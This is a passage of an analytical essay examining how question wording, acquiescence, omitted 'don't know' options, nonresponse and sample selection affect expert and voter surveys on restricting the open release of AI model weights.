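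All 50 statements in the 2023 expert survey described something that labs should or should not do, and agreeing always meant endorsing the proposed practice. Acquiescence, the habit of agreeing with statements, would therefore have raised support for all of them, and the survey had no reversed statements to reveal it. Subtracting 14 points from the 84% who agreed with the statement on open-sourcing leaves 70%. That correction is probably too large, because the experts were well informed and answered online. According to Pew Research Center's *Writing Survey Questions*, acquiescence is more common among less educated and less informed people, and stronger when an interviewer is present.

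The same subtraction would matter more for the 2019 survey of machine-learning researchers. Support for reviewing research before publication would fall from 60% to 46%, about level with opposition. These respondents were highly educated too, so the true correction may be much smaller.

In a September 2023 YouGov poll, 47% of voters opposed open-sourcing powerful models and 23% supported it. Acquiescence, the habit of saying yes to survey questions, is a poor explanation for this opposition. If the pollsters asked whether people supported open-sourcing, acquiescence would have inflated support instead.

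Some respondents to the expert survey may also have misread the statement on open-sourcing. To oppose the restriction, they had to disagree that labs should *not* do something, and Pew Research Center advises against double negatives because they confuse people. An expert in a hurry might have chosen "disagree" to mean that they disagreed with open-sourcing. Only seven people disagreed with the statement, so two such mistakes would make up more than a quarter of the recorded opposition.

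### Leaving out "don't know"

When a survey doesn't offer "don't know" as an option, few people without a view will say so unprompted. After the 2008 presidential election, Pew Research Center asked voters which issue had mattered most to them. Among those who answered in their own words, 43% named something outside the five issues on the pollsters' list, compared with 8% of those who heard the list but were free to name something else. The experiment didn't test "don't know" answers, but it suggests that people treat the options they are given as the only ones allowed.

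The more people are undecided, the more a result could change if they had to choose. The last column below shows the lowest and highest agreement each survey could have found if all undecided people had been required to choose and everyone else had answered as before.

| Proposal | For | Against | Undecided | Range if all had to choose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, 2023: no open-sourcing unless shown to be sufficiently safe | 84% | 14% | 2% | 84–86% |
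| Experts, 2023: notify other labs before deployment | 42% | 13% | 45% | 42–87% |
| Voters, 2023: open-source powerful models | 23% | 47% | 30% | 23–53% |

The experts' answers on open-sourcing would barely have changed. Among voters, support for open-sourcing could have reached a slim majority, but only if every undecided voter had supported it. If the undecided had split evenly, opponents would have led by 62% to 38%. A newspaper could then have reported a large majority against open-sourcing without anyone changing their mind.

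Offering a "don't know" option also has a drawback, since some people who lean one way may choose it to save effort. A pollster can record both the "don't know" answers and the leanings behind them by offering the option first, then asking those who choose it which way they lean.

### Arguments and consequences in the question

A question can raise a consideration that respondents would not have thought of on their own. In January 2003, 68% of Americans told Pew Research Center that they favoured military action in Iraq to end Saddam Hussein's rule, and 25% were opposed. When Pew added "even if it meant that U.S. forces might suffer thousands of casualties" to the question, 43% were in favour and 48% opposed. The risk of casualties was obvious, but some people seem not to have weighed it until the pollsters mentioned it.

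The addition mentioned a drawback and no benefit. A pollster could do the same with a question about open weights by adding "even if criminals could use them" to a proposal to publish the weights, or "even if a few companies ended up controlling the technology" to a proposal to withhold them. Either phrase might change many people's answers, but no experiment has tested them.

The nearest evidence on AI is weaker and shows a smaller effect. In spring 2023, YouGov used three wordings to ask Americans about pausing some AI research and found support of between 58% and 61%. Rethink Priorities then asked 2,444 adults a more neutral version and found 51% support. Its question said that "some" technology leaders had called for a pause, rather than more than 1,000 as in one YouGov version, and added that other leaders disagreed. Rethink Priorities thinks this framing may explain the drop, but the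 two organisations also recruited respondents differently. One YouGov version included a short statement of opposition and still found 60% support, so a counter-argument does not always lower the figure. The warnings in these polls were also vaguer than one of thousands of deaths.

Giving arguments from both sides makes a question fairer, as long as each side would recognise its own case. The AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for tighter controls, wrote the opposing arguments for its polls itself. In January 2025, the case it presented against export controls included the threat to open-source models but left out the claim that published weights help defenders find flaws, which a supporter of open weights would probably have included.

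### Opinions formed on the spot

People also answer questions about things they have never considered. Rethink Priorities warned that AI policy was complicated and probably new to most of its respondents, and that a poll on it might collect "pseudo-opinions". Such respondents put together a sincere answer from the question's wording and whatever it brings to mind, so different wording may produce a different answer.

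In January 2023, Monmouth University found that 9% of Americans expected AI to do more good than harm, while Rethink Priorities put the share at 48% three months later. Monmouth had described AI as computers that can think for themselves, and Rethink Priorities suspects this made people imagine something hostile. Differences in the samples and answer options may also have contributed, but the results would probably not have differed this much if people had held their opinions for years.

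Wording can change people's answers even on a familiar moral question. In a 2005 Pew Research Center survey, 51% of respondents favoured letting doctors give terminally ill patients "the means to end their lives", but only 44% favoured letting doctors assist them "in committing suicide". Wording might matter more for people who have never heard of model weights. To them, "open-sourcing a model" sounds like sharing, while "letting anyone download and modify a model" suggests a loss of control.

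The AI Policy Institute simplified its 2023 question on open-sourcing, which made it easier to answer but did not give an opinion to voters who had none. Some of the 47% who were opposed may have been generally wary of anything called "powerful AI". That wariness is real and may matter at an election, but it does not show what those voters would think if they understood what publishing weights involves. Pollsters could find out by explaining the practice to half of a sample, or by asking the same people again a month later and counting how many changed their answer.

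This doubt applies less to the experts. When Schuett and colleagues asked them about enterprise risk management, a method for handling risks across a whole company, 13 of the 51 chose "I don't know". They were willing to admit ignorance, but none of them did so on open-sourcing. They had evidently come across the subject before, although they may not have considered what evidence of safety they would accept.

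### One release question in four wordings

The following four examples are hypothetical survey questions. All four concern what companies should do, not what the law should forbid. Respondents agree or disagree with the first three and choose between two statements in the last.

- **Bare ban:** "AI companies should never publish the weights of their most powerful models."
- **Ban unless shown safe:** "AI companies should not publish the weights of their most powerful models unless they have shown that it is safe."
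- **Right to release unless shown dangerous:** "AI companies should be free to publish the weights of their most powerful models unless someone has shown that it is dangerous."
- **Balanced choice:** "Which is closer to your view? Companies should keep these weights private until they have shown that publishing is safe. Or: companies should be free to publish these weights until someone has shown that it is dangerous."

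Suppose that a pollster puts them to 100 people of four kinds, in the invented proportions below.

| Respondents | Number | Bare ban | Ban unless shown safe | Right to release unless shown dangerous | Balanced choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Would never publish | 15 | Agree | Agree | Disagree | Private |
| Want proof of safety first | 40 | Disagree | Agree | Disagree | Private |
| Want proof of danger first | 25 | Disagree | Disagree | Agree | Free |
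| Have no view and tend to agree | 20 | Agree | Agree | Agree | 10 each |
| **Counted as favouring restriction** | | **35** | **75** | **55** | **65** |

The hospital security officer from earlier is one of the 40 who want proof of safety. She rejects the unconditional ban but accepts the conditional one, and her group accounts for the whole rise in agreement from 35 to 75. She can give both answers without changing her opinion because the two statements propose different rules.

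The fall from 75 to 55 has another cause. Everyone with a view on who should have to prove what keeps it, but the 20 without a view agree with whichever statement they are given, first one for a restriction and then one for a freedom. The balanced choice gives them no statement to agree with, so they split evenly between the two sides and the result is 65. Hill and Roberts's correction also gives 65, the midpoint of 75 and 55.

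Real respondents would not all fit this pattern. Some of the 15 who would never publish might reject the conditional ban as too lenient, and if all of them did, its support would drop to 60. Some people with firm views might agree with both conditional statements, because the two rules conflict only while a model's safety is in doubt. An engineer who believes that a month of testing always shows whether a model is safe could accept both. Researchers therefore could not assume that everyone who agreed with both was just inclined to agree with any statement.

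A pollster testing these wordings should give each one to a separate random group, because one question can affect the answer to the next. In October 2003, 37% of Americans told Pew Research Center that they favoured legal agreements giving gay couples the rights of married couples, but the figure was 45% among those who had just answered a question about same-sex marriage. Similarly, a conditional ban might seem milder straight after an unconditional one. The pollster should also vary which half of the balanced choice comes first, since people filling in a questionnaire tend to pick the first option.

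### What "powerful" meant in 2023 and means now

The meaning of a survey question can also change over time, even if its wording doesn't. When the experts answered in spring 2023, GPT-4 was the obvious example of a "powerful" model, but open-weight models have since overtaken it. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* reports that it took more than a year for an open-weight model, Meta's Llama-3-405B, to match GPT-4 on one set of tests.

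Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many tests into a single capability index. The original GPT-4 scores about 126, and Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from April 2026, scores about 152. GPT-5.5 Pro, a closed model released the same month, scores 159. For each day from January to late May 2026, Epoch AI took the best open model available and found the most recent date on which no closed model had been clearly better. On average, that date was four months earlier.

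Estimates of how far open models lag behind closed ones depend on what counts as catching up. Epoch AI treats an open model as level with a closed one if it scores higher in at least 5% of simulated re-runs of the data. If the open model must actually have the higher score, the gap grows to six months. Mozilla, which favours open models, estimates a gap of 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks that models can complete. *How far behind are open models* finds that public tests understate the gap, which is almost twice as large on private tests. Epoch AI also cautions that its own figure may be too low.

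The gap is also wider for some dangerous skills. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the best open model, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind in cyber capabilities. GLM-5.3 could still turn Firefox security fixes that users had not yet received into working attacks, for about $1,000 per attack.

Suppose an expert agreed in 2023 that labs should not open-source powerful models unless shown to be sufficiently safe, and in May 2026 a company wants to publish a model that scores 145 on Epoch AI's index. That is 19 points above GPT-4, more than twice the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. She could support the release without contradicting herself. If by "powerful" she meant the leading models of the day, the rule doesn't cover this one, because people can already download a better model. If she meant any model at least as capable as GPT-4, the rule applies, but three years of experience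 with such models may have persuaded her that the company has met the condition.

Another expert might move the opposite way. He disagreed in 2023 because he thought the models of the time were harmless, but he would agree today after reading about the attacks on Firefox. Good practice for measuring change is to repeat the 2023 statement word for word. If researchers did that, her answer might seem to have softened and his to have hardened, even though she would be applying her old standard to new models, and he might be too. The total could also stay at 84% while people answered with completely different models in mind.

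Naming a model or a capability would make clear what the question means, but it could also change the answers. In 2002, 34% of Americans told Pew Research Center that President Bush should focus on foreign policy over domestic policy. When Pew replaced "foreign policy" with "the war on terrorism", 52% chose that option. A question about "models that can help make a biological weapon" would be more precise than one about "powerful models" and would probably frighten more people. Using a score or naming a model such as GPT-4 would be less alarming, though only specialists would know what it implied.

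### Whether abstract wording makes agreement hollow

A serious objection to abstract statements is that respondents can each supply the missing details themselves, so high agreement shows only that few of them imagined a version they disliked. Schuett and colleagues accept that their wording probably raised agreement but call the result "a feature, not a bug", because others can work out the details of a practice once it has broad support.

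The survey's results give some support to wording statements broadly. Two statements, on enterprise risk management and on security standards, named particular frameworks, and both drew unusually many "I don't know" answers. The researchers attribute this to overly specific examples, which can stop people from judging an idea at all. Broad wording also works well for a practice such as third-party audits. Once experts have agreed that labs should commission them, a standards body can settle how long an audit lasts and who pays for it. Some supporters will dislike the outcome, but most will probably still prefer it to no audits.

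Leaving details for later works less well for open-sourcing, because those details are what people in the dispute disagree about: how safe is safe enough, who decides, and which models the rule covers. Suppose that, of the 43 experts who agreed, 22 would judge a release by total harm and 21 by added harm, the two standards described earlier. If each group rejected the other's standard, neither version of the rule would have a majority among the 51 respondents, even though 84% endorsed the abstract rule. The 22–21 split is invented, but nothing in the survey rules it out.

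The field had not settled these details elsewhere either. Schuett and colleagues held a workshop for the invited experts on 5 May 2023, while the survey was still open, and 21 people attended. When asked about obstacles to best practices, participants mentioned the lack of criteria for evaluating dangerous capabilities and the lack of agreed definitions. They also listed how to set thresholds and adjust them over time as an open research question. A lab would have needed such criteria, definitions and thresholds to demonstrate that a release was safe.

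The abstract result still tells a standards body that the idea of a condition is worth working on, but not which condition to write.

For that, researchers would have to ask about the details directly. Lelkes and Weiss (2015), in *Much ado about acquiescence*, describe an often-proposed alternative to agree-or-disagree questions, in which the answer options name what the researcher wants to measure. Experiments comparing the two formats have had mixed results, though more favour the alternative. For open weights, a question in this format might be how much evidence of safety a company should have before it publishes a model as capable as the best closed one: none, its own tests, an independent evaluation, or no amount would be enough. The engineer and the biological weapons researcher described earlier, who could both agree with the 2023 statement, would have to choose different answers.

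## Who was asked, and who was left out

Schuett and colleagues invited 92 experts to their 2023 survey. Of these, 43 agreed with the statement on open-sourcing, eight did not, and 41 never answered. Support among all 92 could therefore be anywhere from 47% to 91%. That range excludes experts who were not invited, including most of those who build open models or study the weapons such models might help to make.

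### How 92 people got onto the list

Schuett and colleagues first identified sectors, including labs, academia, civil society, government and consulting firms. They then identified organisations and individuals within those sectors, and added people from elsewhere. They considered each person's expertise, likely availability and willingness to take part. Some self-selection may therefore have begun before the invitations went out, because the researchers had less reason to invite people they expected to refuse.

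Experts whose employers the researchers didn't think of could be included only as individual additions. Schuett and colleagues concede that they probably missed leading experts and that their list was probably biased towards people they knew. The names of the 33 respondents who agreed to be identified are consistent with this. One worked at the researchers' own institute, the Centre for the Governance of AI. Another, Allan Dafoe of Google DeepMind, had written up the 2019 survey of machine-learning researchers with two of the 2023 survey's authors.

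The field is small, so it would be hard to draw up a list of invitees without including acquaintances. Schuett and colleagues argue that this also makes their small sample less of a problem, because their 92 invitees made up a large part of the leading experts on AGI safety and governance. That defence is fair for a statement about, say, risk committees at AGI labs, but weaker for open-sourcing, which affects many people who have never worked on AGI safety. The researchers suggest that future surveys include safety engineers, people from aviation and nuclear power, and experts earlier in their careers, but they don't mention developers or users of open models.

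The survey team sent reminders to the people it had invited, raised the survey again at its workshop, and followed up in the last three days in case spam filters had caught the earlier emails. The resulting response rate of 55.4% is high. AI Impacts' *FAQ*, which defends that organisation's own surveys of AI researchers, cites an analysis of 199 surveys with a median rate of 26%.

### From 47% to 91%

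Let *x* be the share of the 41 non-respondents who would have agreed with the statement on open-sourcing. Agreement among all 92 is then

$$\frac{51}{92}\times 84.3\% + \frac{41}{92}\times x.$$

If none of the 41 people who didn't answer would have agreed, the result is 43 out of 92, or 47%. If all of them would have, it is 84 out of 92, or 91%. Dominitz and Manski (2024) apply the same reasoning to voters in *Using Total Margin of Error to Account for Non-Sampling Error in Election Polls*. When nothing is known about the people who didn't answer, the width of the range equals their share of everyone asked, here about 45 percentage points.

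The usual margin of error gives a very different impression. For 51 answers with 84.3% agreement, it is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.843\times 0.157}{51}} \approx 10 \text{ points},$$

which suggests support of between 74% and 94%. The upper figure is impossible for the invited group, because eight of the 92 are known not to have agreed and the maximum is therefore 91%. The formula treats the 51 as a random draw, so that only luck separates them from the people who didn't answer. In fact each person decided whether to reply, and may have done so for reasons connected with his or her opinions.

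A bigger survey would not have solved this. If the researchers had invited 920 people and 510 had answered in the same proportions, the margin of error would have shrunk to about 3 points, but the range would still have been 47% to 91%.

The bottom of that range is hard to believe, since all 41 experts who didn't answer would have to withhold agreement from a statement that most of those who answered endorsed. If just four of the 41 agreed, the statement would have majority support among all 92. Support would fall below two-thirds only if at least 23 of the 41 withheld agreement, compared with eight of the 51 who answered.

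Dominitz and Manski show how a pollster can narrow the range by stating an assumption about the people who didn't answer. If between half and nine-tenths of them would have agreed, support among the 92 was between 69% and 87%. A pollster who won't assume anything should report the midpoint of the full range, because that minimizes the largest possible error. Here the midpoint is 69%, and the true figure could be up to 22 points away in either direction.

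It isn't clear which way the 41 people who didn't respond would have leaned. An advocate of open models might have ignored a survey about "AGI labs" because it seemed meant for other people, while a safety researcher who strongly favoured the restriction might have been too busy to reply that fortnight.

### What The Unjournal's reviewers praised and criticised

The two reviews that The Unjournal commissioned appeared in May 2025. According to The Unjournal's abstract, the first reviewer called the survey paper insightful and relevant to policy, and credited it with bringing empirical evidence to the debate on AGI safety measures. The second review was also favourable, although Pacchiardi and Reinstein disclose that it involved a minor conflict of interest.

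The first reviewer mainly worried that people already committed to AGI safety were over-represented. This matters a good deal for open-sourcing, because people who work on preventing AI disasters are probably more willing than most to put the burden of proof on the developer. Schuett and colleagues had no way to check how much it mattered, but AI Impacts could do so in its own 2023 survey. The median researcher there put the chance of human extinction or something similar from AI at 5%, and the median was the same among those who had given little thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, so an excess of worried respondents did not produce the result. Researchers can't make that comparison if they select experts for having thought about the subject.

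The second reviewer pointed out that the researchers had taken some of their 50 statements from what labs already did or planned to do, and that lab staff had then endorsed them. The reviewer suggested an explicit rule for which statements to include. OpenAI and Anthropic were already keeping the weights of their leading models private in 2023, so employees who agreed with the open-sourcing statement may have been approving of their own company's practice. But this can't have raised overall agreement by much, because agreement was lower among lab staff (80%) than among academics and civil society (91%), and leaving out lab staff would raise the overall figure.

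The first reviewer, discussing the difference between agreeing with a practice and carrying it out, asked whether respondents would still support outside audits, or hiring outsiders to attack a model in search of flaws, if these significantly delayed products. A similar question about weights would be whether a lab should still hold back its model if proving it safe took a year and a foreign competitor published an equally good one in the meantime. Respondents to the 2023 survey didn't have to say how long a delay or how large a loss they would accept.

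The second reviewer also thought that the researchers went beyond their evidence when they concluded that labs need to improve their risk management. Expert agreement that labs should have a chief risk officer does not show that labs lack one. The researchers based their claim instead on what labs had made public about themselves.

### Which experts a question about open weights needs

Someone who has published a large open model knows which safety checks are practical before release and what they cost. Security researchers can judge whether attackers would gain more from the weights than defenders would. Biosecurity specialists know at which steps most attempts to make a pathogen fail, so they can judge whether a model's advice would help with those steps. Academics who study the internal workings of models would lose the most from a restriction, because an API doesn't usually let them inspect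 the weights. Researchers in China work in a country that now produces several of the leading open models.

The two surveys of experts and researchers reached these people unevenly.

| Kind of expert | Machine-learning researchers, 2019 | Experts, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Developers of open models | Probably some, but few who build products | At least one person from Hugging Face and one from OpenMined |
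| Security researchers | Only if they published at a machine-learning conference | Unknown: the list gives employers, not specialities |
| Biosecurity specialists | Very unlikely | Unknown, for the same reason |
| Academics who depend on open weights | Probably many | 11 to 13 academics, chosen for work on AGI safety and governance |
| Researchers in China | Very few | None among the 33 named; 18 unnamed |

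Hugging Face runs the website where many developers publish their models, and OpenMined develops open-source software for working with private data. The inclusion of people from both shows that the researchers did not limit themselves to people who keep models closed, but it doesn't show how either person answered. Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face had earlier helped write OpenAI's announcement of the full GPT-2 release, so she had first-hand experience of staged release. Andrew Trask of OpenMined works on tools that let researchers analyse data without receiving a copy, and someone in that field might favour open code and still want weights kept on a server.

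The 2019 survey probably included many more people who use published models in their research, but Zhang and colleagues asked them about sharing models in general, not about withholding dangerous ones. Most of the experts who answered the more relevant question in 2023 were not people whose work would suffer from a restriction. So few respondents to the 2019 survey did research in China that Zhang and colleagues left them out of a chart on trust in the American and Chinese militaries.

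Total agreement could rise or fall depending on which of the missing experts were added. If Schuett and colleagues had also surveyed 50 developers of open models and 15 had agreed with the statement, total agreement would have been 58 out of 101, or 57%. If they had instead added 50 biosecurity specialists and 48 had agreed, it would have been 90%, with the original respondents' answers unchanged in both cases. Researchers can use a register of adults to work out how many pensioners belong in a sample of the public, but they have no comparable way to decide how many biosecurity specialists belong in a sample of "experts". A future survey could avoid the problem by reporting results for each kind of expert separately, with enough people in each group to make the figures useful.

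### Inviting every author at a conference

The 2019 survey invited conference authors whether or not the researchers knew them, instead of hand-picking people, but had a much lower response rate as a result. Only 373 of the 3,030 people contacted answered the question on reviewing research before publication, and 223 of them agreed. Without assumptions about how the rest would have answered, support among everyone contacted could be anywhere from 7% to 95%.

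In *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), which draws on the same 2019 survey, Zhang and colleagues collected public information on 446 randomly chosen non-respondents. Respondents were more likely than non-respondents to work in academia and had lower h-indexes, a measure of how much a researcher has published and how often others cite it. Zhang and colleagues saw no worrying bias in this. But among respondents who rated trained models, academics were somewhat keener on sharing them than industry researchers were, so the survey may slightly overstate support for sharing.

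Such comparisons can only detect differences in traits that appear on a CV, not in opinions on open weights. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), an earlier survey of conference authors, made a similar check and ruled out large bias from the traits it measured, but not from others. A researcher who thinks fears about AI are overblown may have the same job title and citation count as a worried colleague, but be much less inclined to fill in a questionnaire on AI governance.

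AI Impacts tries to prevent people from choosing whether to respond based on their interest in the subject. Its 2023 invitation, sent to about 20,000 authors, described the subject only as "the future of AI progress", and many respondents were paid. About 15% took part. Women responded at about 66% of the average rate, and people who did their undergraduate degrees in Asia responded at 84% of it. If the 2019 survey also underrepresented people who studied in Asia, it may have understated support for sharing trained models, since people with Asian degrees supported it most.

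### Voters who join online panels

Polling companies such as YouGov recruit volunteers who agree to take surveys online, and then select respondents from among them. Most of the public never joins, so there is no response rate comparable to the 55.4% in the expert survey. Pollsters use weighting to adjust for groups that are over- or under-represented. If young men make up 12% of voters but 6% of respondents, each young man's answer counts double. Pollsters still have to assume that the young men who answer surveys think like those who don't. Those who join panels may be more at ease with technology than other young men, and weighting by age and sex would not correct for that difference.

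Telephone polls have the same difficulty, which Dominitz and Manski quantify for a New York Times/Siena College poll from the summer of 2024. Interviewers called more than 113,000 voters and 1,532 answered, a response rate of 1.4%. Among those who named a candidate, 54.4% chose Donald Trump, with a conventional margin of error of 2.5 points. With no assumptions about the other 98.6% of voters called, the best estimate of his support is 50.1%, with a total margin of error of 49.3 points. If his support among them was 0 to 10 points lower than among respondents, the estimate is 49.5% and the margin about 5 points.

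Even the second assumption doubles the reported margin of error and turns a lead into a near tie. The 2023 YouGov poll's finding of opposition to open-sourcing is more robust, because opponents led by 47% to 23% and a modest difference between panel members and other voters would not reverse that. But such a difference could easily put the true level of opposition outside the stated margin of 3.2 points.

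### Who paid for the question

Organisations on both sides of the debate have paid for or published much of the available evidence, including the AI Policy Institute's voter polls and Mozilla's figure on developers' use of open models. A sponsor can get a helpful result without falsifying anything, because it chooses the question. A group that wants restrictions can ask whether voters worry about bad actors, while a group that opposes them can ask how many developers use open models. Both answers may be accurate, but a reader who sees only one will get a lopsided picture.

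The 2023 expert survey was not neutral either. Most of its authors went on to co-write the paper by Seger and colleagues, which favours limits on open release. Their online summary of the survey describes "overwhelming support" for practices such as audits and risk assessments, but omits the caution about sampling in the survey paper's limitations section. However, they registered their analysis plan in advance and published the answers, apart from demographic data and written comments, so critics can recalculate the results, though they can't change who was asked.

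AI Impacts denies that funders influence its surveys. It says that money for this kind of work has been easy to find and that much of it goes to respondents, to reduce the bias that critics suspect. This is the organisation's own account, and it addresses concerns about deliberate distortion better than concerns about the choice of questions. The 2019 survey offers some independent reassurance. Respondents who did research in the United States gave the American military an average trust score of just 0.73 out of 3, even though the Minerva Research Initiative, a US Defense Department programme, helped pay for the survey.

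### Why subtraction doesn't give the gap between experts and voters

The gap between experts and voters depends on the choice of figures. Subtracting the 47% of voters who opposed open-sourcing from the 84% of experts who supported the restriction gives 37 points, but other comparisons are just as easy to defend. The table uses the expert survey and two YouGov polls from 2023.

| Experts | Voters | Apparent gap |
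|---|---|---|
| 84% would restrict open-sourcing unless shown to be safe | 47% oppose open-sourcing | 37 points |
| 86%, counting only those who took a side | 67%, counting only those who took a side | 19 points |
| 84% would restrict open-sourcing unless shown to be safe | 65% would make developers demonstrate safety before any release | 19 points |
| 86%, counting only those who took a side | 86%, counting only those who took a side | None |

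Leaving out the undecided, who were far more common among voters, shrinks the gap from 37 points to 19. The gap disappears if the voters' question is also about proof of safety, though that question covered every kind of release. None of the four rows shows the real gap, because the two groups answered different questions in each. The expert figure could also be many points too high or too low for the invited group, and it is uncertain how well that group represents experts.

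Zhang and colleagues came closer to a proper comparison by asking researchers questions similar to those in a 2018 survey of the American public. But the two groups sometimes judged different things. For example, the public rated OpenAI while it was a non-profit, and the researchers rated it after it had announced a partly commercial structure. Two surveys of researchers have the same problem. The share who wanted AI safety to have higher priority rose from 47% in 2016 to 68% in 2019, but the surveys defined AI safety differently, which Zhang and colleagues warn may explain the rise.

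The American public gave its military an average trust score of 1.56, more than twice the researchers' 0.73, and small changes in wording are unlikely to explain the whole gap. But nobody has yet asked both groups even a roughly similar question about open weights.
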